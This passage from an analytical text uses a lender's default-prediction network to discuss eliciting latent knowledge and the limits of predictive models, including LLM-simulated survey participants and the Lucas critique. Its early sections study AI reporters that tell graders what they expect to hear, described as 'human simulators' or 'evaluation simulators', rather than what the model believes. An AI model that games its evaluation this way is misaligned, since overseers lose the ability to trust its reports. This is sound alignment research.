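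A customer who hides a debt makes the lender's records misleading, just as the robber makes the camera's footage misleading. Her statements show a regular salary, rent paid on time and ordinary spending on groceries. If the network still gives her a 60% chance of default, it is relying on something that a loan officer reading the same statements would miss. A direct translator might report a debt, while a human simulator would report that her finances look fine.

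Christiano and colleagues claim only that training could produce the simulator. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they use a game in which one player proposes a method and another looks for a possible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. In December 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

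### Two theorems about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. Their co-authors include Richens and Everitt, and they build on those two researchers' theorem about robust agents. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether a customer has a hidden debt, and let *o* be everything the reporter observes. Write *P* for probabilities in a true causal model of the environment and *P*ₐ for probabilities in the reporter's own model. An answer *y* is honest if

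$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

An honest answer is the one most probable under the reporter's own model, even if it is false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the referee passes on one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful.

The definition covers single answers rather than probabilities because language models mostly produce plain assertions. This is a drawback for the lender. If the network assigns a 30% chance to a hidden debt, the honest answer is "no", although 30% might be enough to refuse the loan. The log loss used for default is one well-known way to reward honest probabilities, but the lender can calculate it only after learning what happened.

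The grader, *E*, makes its own best guess at *Y* and gives the reporter a reward of 1 if the reporter's answer matches that guess and 0 if not. When the grader is always right, the reporter maximises its expected reward by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty.

Random errors by a grader need not stop the honest answer from scoring best. Suppose the records imply a 70% chance of a hidden debt for certain customers, and the officers who grade the answers are right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a debt. Then "yes" matches the officers' guess with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and "no" with probability 0.34, so the honest answer, "yes", still scores higher. But if these customers keep tidy files and officers guess "no" for 90% of them, "no" scores 0.9 on average and "yes" only 0.1.

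Friedl and colleagues call mistakes of this sort learnable. They exist if, for some question and some set of conditions σ that occurs in training,

$$\arg\max_y P_\sigma(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P_\sigma(Y = y \mid o)$$

The left side is the best prediction of the grader's guess, and the right side is the best prediction of the truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible average reward under every relevant change in conditions. Such an agent earns the most reward by matching the grader, so it answers "no". An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that the agent must also have an accurate causal model of its environment. "Yes" is more probable in that model, so the agent's answer is not honest.

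A less capable network might not learn about the officers' blind spot, and its reports might be more honest as a result. A lender that expects to keep improving its network has little reason to rely on this.

The natural remedy is to train only on cases that the officers get right. The lender could pick files where the answer is plain, for instance because a customer makes monthly payments to a loan company she left off her application. By Theorem 5.2, a training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the set *S* of training conditions, and if the grader is never wrong within *S* but is wrong under some condition outside it.

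To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the most probable truth and the other rewards matching the grader:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o), \qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

Here *D* is the agent's answer, and each reward is 0 otherwise. Throughout *S*, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always pursues Ũ gets full marks in training, just as an honest one does. The two agents give different answers only when the grader is wrong. For the lender, that happens when the network assesses the customer who repays her cousin in cash, because an officer would think she had no debt.

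### What "impossible" means here

Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter. Training may still produce one, and the theorem doesn't show that a simulator is more likely. The lender might train on perfectly labelled files and get an honest reporter, but be unable to tell this from the reporter's marks.

The theorem depends mainly on the condition about indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may output either, "for all the developers know". So indifference can describe the developers' ignorance as well as the training itself. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, such as the shortcut of identifying distressed borrowers by the name of a closed factory. If somebody showed that training reliably finds honest reporters more easily than simulators, the theorem would no longer apply.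 The paper's abstract states more broadly that no training strategy based on behavioural feedback alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the proof supports this only if nothing else about training favours one agent over the other.

The objection that the theorem is nearly true by definition is partly fair, since a procedure that may return either of two agents may return the wrong one. But it was not obvious that perfect grading would leave the tie in place, and many people's first idea for making a model honest is to grade it more carefully. Theorem 5.1 is harder to dismiss because it shows that the simulator is certain, not just possible. However, it holds only for perfectly capable agents, in "almost all" environments, and when the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. Lending can violate the last condition, because the answer may decide whether the customer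 gets a loan.

Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. This may well be false for behaviour. The network might track a dozen overlapping patterns of strain that no loan officer has a word for, rather than separating customers who hide debts from those who forget to mention them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. Their assumption makes the problem easier than the one the lender faces, so dropping it is unlikely to help the lender.

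### Whether honesty is cheaper

Christiano suggested penalising computation during training. A simulator has to work out what is true and then what to say about it, whereas an honest reporter can stop after the first step, so the penalty might favour the honest reporter. His reservation was that favouring the model that needs the least computation, rather than the one that is simplest to describe, could make the model worse at its main task.

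A simulator also may not need to work out the truth at all. After publishing the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* rejects many of them by describing cases in which simulating a human is much simpler and much faster than translating honestly. A loan officer who works through a ten-point checklist would be such a case, because a reporter could run the checklist with very little computation but might have to combine thousands of internal numbers to read a hidden debt out of the network. If a single number happened to track hidden debts, honest translation would be easier than running the checklist. The lender would have to know how its network stores information about hidden debts to tell which method needs less computation.

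### Feedback from inside the network

Theorem 5.2 concerns feedback on behaviour, so one could avoid its conclusion by also giving feedback on what happens inside the network, if tools for reading networks are good enough. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work. Many of the proposals the Alignment Research Center received took this approach.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. That state may differ for two customers with equally tidy files. A simulator gives the same answer for both, but an honest reporter may not. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state to choose randomly among the answers a grader would believe. Its answers vary as required but give the lender no information.

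Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. In a series of imagined robberies, the robber puts a screen in front of the vault's camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the movement fits between two frames and the footage no longer shows it. At that point a simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while an honest reporter's answer hardly changes. But a predictor might store information as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then change the predictor's state only a little but change the meaning a lot, so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

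These counterexamples describe networks that could exist but that nobody has found. They are good reason to deny that a proposal is guaranteed to work, which was the standard the Center had set, but much weaker reason to think it would fail on the lender's network.

### Designing a model instead of searching for one

Flint concluded that the problem lies in how people do machine learning. They define a large set of possible models, choose a way to score them, and search for one that scores well. He pointed out that nobody makes chopsticks by producing sticks of various shapes and scoring them. Engineers designed aeroplanes, railways and ballpoint pens from principles they understood, perhaps using search for a few components. He argued that if scoring cannot distinguish an honest model from a simulator, people should design more of the model themselves.

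Christiano replied that the record of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but that search was far outperforming design in AI and there were no competitive designs to imitate. He preferred to prepare for a future that relies on search, and said he might turn to design if search began to look hopeless. He also thought AI systems might eventually do the designing.

Another commenter raised a difficulty that matters more for models of behaviour. Even if people understand every part of a learning system when they switch it on, once it has read a book it will contain things they didn't put there. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would probably still search for explanations of its data, and argued only that its overall structure should come from design. The lender could understand its learning algorithm completely and still not know what the algorithm had learned about its customers.

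A designed model such as McFadden's avoids this but is usually somewhat less accurate. Christiano's reply is strong where the loss of accuracy is large, but Nubank's network improved only slightly on the older pipeline of hand-made features. Flint's advice is fairly easy to follow when the gap is this small. It is harder to follow for a model like Centaur, because no single designed model covers the same range of experiments.

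### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a predictor designed not to pursue any goals of its own. People would train it on data they had first rewritten. Their 2026 paper also offers a partial answer to the elicitation problem.

The rewriting separates people's claims from facts. If a customer writes on her application that she has no other debts, the dataset records that she wrote this, along with the date and the source. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. In a bank's data, the amount of a transfer would presumably be a measurement, while the word "salary" in its description would be a claim by the sender.

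Whether the customer really has other debts becomes a latent statement, written in the same form as a fact but with an unknown truth value. When someone makes a claim, the predictor has to consider that the claim's being true is one possible explanation for why they made it. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data.

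Suppose 20% of applicants have another debt. Everyone without one writes "none" on the form, and so do 80% of those with one. Among applicants who write "none", the probability of a debt is 0.16/0.96, or about 17%. This customer also withdraws the same sum in cash every month, which is four times as common among people who conceal a debt as among people without one. That raises the probability to 44%. A system that had learned to imitate applicants would say "none", but Scientist AI, asked whether the debt exists, should answer 44%.

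The example includes figures that nobody would have if the lender had never observed a hidden debt. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to infer them, because one real debt can explain the cash withdrawals, the late rent and the deposits in a cousin's account more compactly than three unrelated habits can. They also expect a system that has learned what "has a debt" means in well-documented cases to apply the phrase correctly elsewhere, as language models often do with familiar words in new combinations. They describe both expectations as premises that still need testing.

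Bengio (2025) acknowledged in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the proposal doesn't fully solve the elicitation problem. The system might withhold something it knows by answering that it is unsure. But he argued that with enough data and computing power, it will not be confidently wrong about matters that have a definite answer. For uncertain matters, he said, an operator can ask whether the probability lies in a given range. A lender could then rely on a confident statement that the chance of a hidden debt is below 5%, and treat "unsure" as a warning. The 2026 paper still describes the problem as not fully resolved, since a network could hold beliefs that none of its statements express. Its safety argument covers severe harms that would take many coordinated errors, but not the ordinary mistakes due to too little data or computing power that a lender would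 mostly face.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, citing a 2025 version of it. Theorem 5.1 seems to matter less, however, if the dataset records an officer's mistaken judgement as something the officer wrote, because the model then has to explain the judgement instead of treating it as the correct answer. The theorem would matter again if mistaken judgements were recorded as facts, and Bengio and colleagues concede that rare errors in the rewriting are possible.

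Theorem 5.2 is a more serious problem for Scientist AI. A predictor could treat "she has a hidden debt" as meaning that she has one, or as meaning that a careful reader of her records would conclude that she has one. Where the dataset contains verified facts, the two readings may agree perfectly. Bengio and colleagues are relying on the assumption that the first reading explains the rest of the data better, so that training would favour it. If they are right, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that training favour neither reading. If they are wrong, Scientist AI could be an evaluation simulator too.

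An audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named this one. He had arguments that the meaning of latent statements shouldn't drift during training, but he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements still meant what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This test would catch a statement that had drifted into nonsense, but it might miss one that had drifted towards what a person would say, because ordinary language models learn largely by imitating what people write.

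The proposal would not work on the lender's existing network, because that network contains codes for transactions and no statements that could be true or false. The lender would have to train a new predictor on rewritten data. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the rewriting but does not give a finished algorithm.

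## What a record of accurate predictions shows

A lender that doesn't know why its neural network made a particular forecast can still check how the network's past forecasts turned out. If the network gave 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of default and about 50 of them defaulted, the lender has good reason to trust the next 5% forecast for a similar applicant. But accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions don't show whether the network can predict if a payment reminder would help, or how many customers would default in a recession.

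Most of the evidence on how far a record of accurate predictions carries over to new cases comes from language models that stand in for people in surveys and experiments. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, along with a survey question or the material from an experiment, and the model produces the answer that person might give. Researchers can often compare these answers with those real people gave to the same questions.

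### Matching people's answers

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the interview. The simulations scored 85% at reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The score is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that 85% is therefore not the share of answers that matched. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the score is 85%. Simulations given only demographic facts about each person scored about 70%.

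Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's existing answers to more than 500 questions about personality, preferences and reasoning. Twins like these had scored 88% in an earlier test, on a measure similar to Park's. Peng and colleagues put both the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. On their accuracy measure, 1 means that twin and person agree exactly, and a miss of one point on a seven-point scale gives 0.83.

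| What the model had about each person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the twins' accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer, since the model did nearly as well with no information about the person. The correlation is a better test of whether a twin resembles its own human, because it is high only if the people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. The long questionnaire raised the correlation, but 0.20 is still low. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, and that figure can be high even if a model captures only which statements most people agree with.

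Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Centaur, but the best correlation they got was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

The lender can make the same mistake when it judges its own network's record. If 5% of customers default, a program that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time. The useful comparison is with the best forecast that ignores what the network is supposed to have learned.

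Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specialised system with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on survey questions that were new to the system. The Claude models, which were given a few examples, differed from the real distribution of answers by 0.037 and 0.033, so moving 3 or 4% of the simulated respondents to a different answer would have produced a perfect match. The specialised system's error was 0.047. On another set of questions its error was 0.045, while using the national figure alone gave an error of 0.056, so here too a crude baseline accounts for much of the accuracy.

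### Predicting the effect of an intervention

To decide whether to send payment reminders, the lender needs to estimate a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with no intervention. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether simulated participants could be used to estimate such effects. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 simulate people in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

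The 2026 version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and adds 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The model also systematically overestimated the size of effects. Correlation does not measure this error, because a model that always predicted exactly twice the true effect would have a perfect correlation of 1. The lender could use such a model to choose which of ten reminders to test first, but not to work out whether the best one would recover its cost.

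Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. They also produced larger effects than the human participants had. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that in the same study the models found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human experiments had found none.

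The 81% and 83% figures are each the highest among the three models and may come from different models. If one model had both rates, a significant result in simulation would not help predict whether a human study would find an effect, though it might still help predict the effect's direction. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect real effects, in which case the 83% overstates the problem.

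One likely cause is that simulated people are too alike. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and Hullman and colleagues list several other studies with the same finding. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 2 points on average. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 and the difference is far from significant. If the standard deviation is 5, the standard error is 0.7 and the difference is clearly significant. Simulated participants are also cheap, and with 10,000 in each group even a trivial difference will be significant.

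Simulations can also leave out things that determine an experiment's outcome, such as fatigue. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways for a program to learn a user's preferred style of article summary. When GPT-4o simulated the users, both methods beat a program that learned nothing. With 30 real people, only one method reduced the amount of editing over time, and everyone who used it seemed to have resorted to cutting out sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue and declined to call that method better. The groups had only 8 to 13 people each, so the study is more a cautionary example than a measurement.

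### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A lender usually has plenty of data on what customers do now and none on what a new reminder would change. If it uses simulated customers to estimate the reminder's effect, the estimate can be wrong even when their answers resemble those of real customers. Researchers use the term statistical realism for how closely simulated responses match the distribution, averages or individual values of real ones.

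A model's answers can be realistic without its estimate of an effect being accurate, and vice versa. Suppose real customers rate their chance of paying on time at 60 on average without a reminder and 64 with one, an effect of 4. A model that predicts 70 and 74 is ten points too high both times but gets the effect exactly right. A model that predicts 59 and 67 is never off by more than three points but doubles the effect.

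Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how often this happens. They used a climate change experiment whose organisers randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. Some participants, for instance, read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to future generations. The organisers measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, each on a scale of 0 to 100. They measured action by the number of trees participants earned through a tedious task, from 0 to 8, which Li and Ji converted to the same 0 to 100 scale.

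Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile, including age, country, education, possessions and politics, along with the text of any intervention the participant had been through. For comparison, they fitted two standard regression models to people's real answers to the same questions, which gave the regressions an advantage. The language models' answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points per person on average, and the regressions' by 23.0 and 23.7, a ratio of only 1.07. But on the average effects of the interventions, the language models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4, a ratio of 2.10. An analyst who looked only at the error per person would have thought the two kinds of model about equally good.

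Li and Ji next chose a prompting method as a careful analyst would in practice. They tried several on 5,093 people who had received no intervention and looked for the one whose answers were closest to the real ones. The chosen method added the answers of six similar real people to each prompt. It gave the most realistic answers for all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The error in Claude's estimates of the effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The estimates got worse even though the six people had been through the same intervention as the participant, which is information nobody would have about an untried reminder.

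Another prompt, which had the model first reason about the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, improved the effects in eight of the nine combinations. Its realism was mixed, so selecting for realism would not reliably have picked it. Realism also did not show where the effects could be trusted, as the correlation between the two kinds of error across countries was 0.10. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

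Li and Ji's explanation is that the models infer what people do from what they believe. Belief in climate change had a correlation with action of only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among those GPT simulated with the basic prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in some of the interventions, the simulated attitudes generally shifted accordingly, but the simulated actions did not follow any clear pattern. The explanation can't be complete, though, because the prompt with the most accurate effects overall also had the strongest correlation between belief and action, at 0.75. In six further tests, Li and Ji told the model to ignore or loosen the link, and its estimates for action got worse in four and clearly better in only one.

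Li and Ji tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models some way behind the best available, and leave open whether larger or newer ones would show the same gap. The arithmetic about reminders applies to any model, but the ratio of 2.10 may not. Training on experiments might also narrow the gap. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model matched the distribution of responses in unseen studies 36% better. That is an improvement in realism and doesn't show that the model's effects improved as well.

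### Results the model may have read

A language model can also predict an experiment correctly because its training text included the published result, a problem researchers call leakage. A model that has memorized a famous finding will reproduce it in a test, but it will have no published result to reproduce when the lender uses it to predict the effect of the lender's own reminder.

Peng and colleagues found signs of leakage. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option a form has already selected, in a classic published experiment but not in an unpublished one. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants. Only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, had tested the models on new scenarios and compared them with human forecasters. Its correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's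 training data ended, so leakage is unlikely to explain its main result.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the best test so far of current models on unseen results. Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and had the models forecast the effects without access to the web. She compared the forecasts with results from papers that first appeared after each model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. She measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that errors on school grades could be compared with errors on incomes.

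Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The root-mean-square effect was therefore about 0.20 standard deviations, and Astra's root-mean-square error was about 0.15. Part of that error is chance variation in the experiments. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and roughly 80% of them did. When a model gave a wide range, its forecast tended to be further off.

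These figures are much more encouraging than Li and Ji's, and the exaggeration that Hewitt and colleagues found was smaller here. When Astra's forecast was larger by 1, the real effect was larger by 0.86 on average. But Vivalt asked the models to forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants one by one, and she did not measure realism, so we can't tell from her study whether stronger models would pass Li and Ji's test. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from better models. On the same papers, the older GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, but the more recent models all had similar errors, and a few papers accounted for much of the error.

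Economists also choose which experiments to run, and they usually test interventions they have some reason to expect will work. The record of accurate predictions probably covers a reminder that resembles hundreds of earlier ones, but it might not cover an unusual scheme with no counterpart among the 21 papers.

### Correcting a simulation with real people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending a conclusion drawn from simulated people. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated answers resemble human ones in some cases, then uses simulated answers without adjustment in other cases. In statistical calibration, the researcher adjusts the simulated results for the error measured on a smaller sample of real people.

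They argue that heuristic validation cannot guarantee an unbiased answer, even with an accurate model and no leakage, because the model's small errors may be correlated with the variables the researcher is studying. Suppose a model slightly overstates how much supporters of one party give to charity and understates it for the other party. Its average error could be zero, but its estimate of the difference between the parties would still be wrong. In a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher could rule this out by checking the model's predictions against real answers for everyone of interest, but would then no longer need the model.

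Human-sample correction needs far fewer real answers. Suppose the lender wants to know how customers would rate a new repayment plan from 0 to 100. It simulates 10,000 customers, and their average rating is 62. It also asks 200 randomly chosen real customers and compares their ratings with the simulated ratings for the same people. The simulated ratings are 9 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53.

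The lender could instead have averaged the 200 real answers and skipped the simulation. Which estimate is more precise depends on how closely the simulated ratings follow the real ones from person to person. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{sim}}^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{s_{\text{error}}^2}{200}}$$

where *s*ₛᵢₘ is the standard deviation of the simulated ratings and *s*ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ that of the errors. If these are 20 and 15, the standard error is 1.08. The real ratings have a standard deviation of 25, so the 200 people alone would give a standard error of 1.77, and the lender would have to ask about 536 people to do as well without the simulation. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 30, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.13. It is still right on average, but the lender would have done better to ignore the simulation.

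A refinement avoids most of this risk by choosing how much weight to give the simulation:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{200} - \bar{f}_{10{,}000})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the average real rating, the two *f̄* terms are the average simulated ratings for the 200 and the 10,000, and λ is the weight. If the 200 people average 52 and their simulations average 61, a weight of 1 gives 53, as before, and a weight of 0 gives 52, the plain average of the real answers. When the errors have a standard deviation of 30, the best weight is about 0.15 and the standard error is 1.75, only slightly better than the 1.77 from real people alone.

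With the best weight, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real answers. For *n* real people and *N* simulated ones, the correction is worth multiplying the real sample by

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2 \frac{N}{N+n}}$$

In the favourable case above, the correlation is 0.8, which makes 200 people equivalent to about 536. At 0.20, the average correlation for Peng and colleagues' twins, they would be equivalent to 208. Hullman and colleagues also report small gains. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, and a study of two social surveys found gains of up to 14%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several such methods improve precision and provides software for dividing a budget between real and simulated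 people.

The correction works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the customers the lender cares about and the model was not trained on their answers. If only satisfied customers reply to the survey, the lender learns the model's error for satisfied customers. The correction also applies only to the question the 200 people answered. To correct an estimate of a reminder's effect, the lender would have to send the reminder to some real customers and withhold it from others, which is the kind of small experiment it had hoped to avoid.

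### Forecasts of real events

Elections, wars and recessions are good tests of a forecaster because their outcomes haven't happened when the forecast is made, so they can't be in the training data. Vivalt, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. A record like this is strong evidence about similar questions that will be settled soon and whose possible outcomes are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. It is much weaker evidence about rare or distant events, because the record contains few of them.

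Suppose one forecaster gives a kind of event a 30% chance each time, another gives it 60%, and the first is right. After about 16 independent cases, the outcomes will typically be 20 times as probable under the first forecaster's figure as under the second's. If the figures are 1% and 3%, and 1% is right, reaching the same ratio takes about 325 cases. But the second forecaster overstates the risk threefold, which matters a great deal to anyone setting aside money against it.

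A large bank can collect 325 cases of fraud risk in an hour, but it can't do that for recessions. It may have 100,000 loans outstanding when a recession begins, but because they all go through the same one, together they provide roughly one test of the network's predictions about recessions. A network can therefore have an excellent record over ten ordinary years, with millions of correct forecasts, and almost no record of predicting the losses that could ruin the lender.

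Forecasts about the distant future have a similar problem. To find out whether its network is good at predicting default over ten years, the lender would have to wait ten years, by which time it would have replaced the network. It could instead train a new copy on records that stop in 2010 and see how well that copy forecasts the following decade. This is harder with a language model, since someone would have to remove everything written after 2010 from its training text. Even a good result would be about a past decade, and would be weak evidence about whether forecasts hold up when the rules change.

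### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors can be detected before any outcome is known, because the forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a network gives a customer an 8% chance of defaulting within 12 months and a 6% chance of defaulting within 24 months. Anyone who defaults within 12 months has also defaulted within 24, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Whatever the true probabilities are, at least one of the forecasts is off by a percentage point or more.

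In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what is wrong with such forecasts. Someone who trades at the network's prices can sell a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if the customer defaults within 12 months, and buy one for $6 that pays $100 if she defaults within 24. The trader keeps the $2 difference if she never defaults, or if she defaults in the first year, when the two payments cancel out. If she defaults in the second year, the trader makes $102, so the network loses money in every case.

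Similar checks work for conditional forecasts. If a model puts the chance of a recession at 20%, and a customer's chance of default at 30% with a recession and 5% without one, its overall forecast for her should be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. If that forecast is 16% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The lender could run thousands of these checks overnight, including on recessions and ten-year defaults, where there are few outcomes to test forecasts against. But the checks need a model that makes several related forecasts, and a network that outputs only the chance of default within a year gives the lender little to compare.

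Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that predicted twice as many defaults as really occur, at every horizon and in every kind of economy, could be perfectly consistent. Training a model to pass would also reward it for making its answers agree, which it could do by changing correct answers to fit mistaken ones. Li and Ji recommend their own test, which uses reversed arguments, when there are no experiments to compare a simulation with, but they warn that coherent responses cannot establish that the estimated effects are accurate.

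## Predicting behaviour after the rules change

Suppose the lender's officers phone some borrowers shortly before a payment is due, choosing only people who seemed likely to default when they applied. Nobody records that impression. Of the borrowers they phone, 12% default, compared with 4% of the rest. The network's inputs include the call log, so it accurately predicts a higher risk for phoned borrowers. A manager who took this to mean that the calls cause defaults would stop the calls. But the calls reduce defaults, and without them 15% of those borrowers would default.

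The network predicts what happens to people who are in a given situation, while the manager needs to know what would happen if the lender put people in it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first is P(*y* | *x*) and the second is P(*y* | do(*x*)). Here *y* is default, *x* is whether the borrower gets a call, and "do" means that someone sets *x* for everybody, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. If one borrower in ten is shaky, and calls make no difference to the other nine, the figures are:

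| | Call | No call |
|---|---|---|
| In the records, P(*y* given *x*) | 12% | 4% |
| If the lender did this to everyone, P(*y* given do(*x*)) | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The 5.1% is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4%. In the records, borrowers who get a call default 8 points more often, yet phoning everyone instead of no one would lower the default rate by 0.3 points. The rule that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was similarly misleading because hospitals were already treating those patients differently.

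The lender would have to skip some calls at random, because officers phone every shaky borrower and so the records contain none who went without a call. More records of the same kind would not help, and writing down the officers' impressions would not be enough. With about 2,000 shaky borrowers called and another 2,000 not called, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 15%. Simulated borrowers are a poor substitute because their treatment effects can be far off.

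Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "observational accuracy" for a model's average loss on data like its training data, and "interventional accuracy" for its average loss after someone has changed the process behind the data. They argue that features which directly cause an outcome stay predictive after such a change, while shortcuts may not. This claim needs qualifying when another cause is missing from the data. The calls affect default, but the network learned a relationship with the wrong sign because its data didn't include shakiness, the other cause.

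### The Lucas critique

A lender that had measured the effect of every call correctly would still face another problem, which is that people may change their habits when the rules change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised this against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

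where *y* describes the state of the economy, *x* includes the government's policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists put different future values of *x* into the equation and kept *F* and θ as they were.

Lucas objected that *F* and θ summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and how many machines firms buy. These decisions depend partly on what people expect to happen, which depends on the policy in force. If people understand that the policy has changed, they will decide differently, so *F* and θ will change too. A regularity estimated under one policy may therefore fail under another, however well it fitted the old data.

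Suppose the lender charges a late fee once a payment is more than 10 days late. Careful customers who are short of cash pay on day 9, so the people who pay on day 15 are mostly in real trouble, and the network learns to treat paying on day 15 as a sign of risk. The lender then extends the grace period to 20 days. Careful customers start paying on day 15, and the network marks them as risky.

Lucas worked out how large such errors could be for a tax credit on new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax changes on investment by assuming that firms expected each change to be permanent. But governments often wanted the credit to be temporary, so that firms would buy machines sooner. In Lucas's model, when the credit switches on, the increase in the amount of machinery firms want is proportional to

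$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

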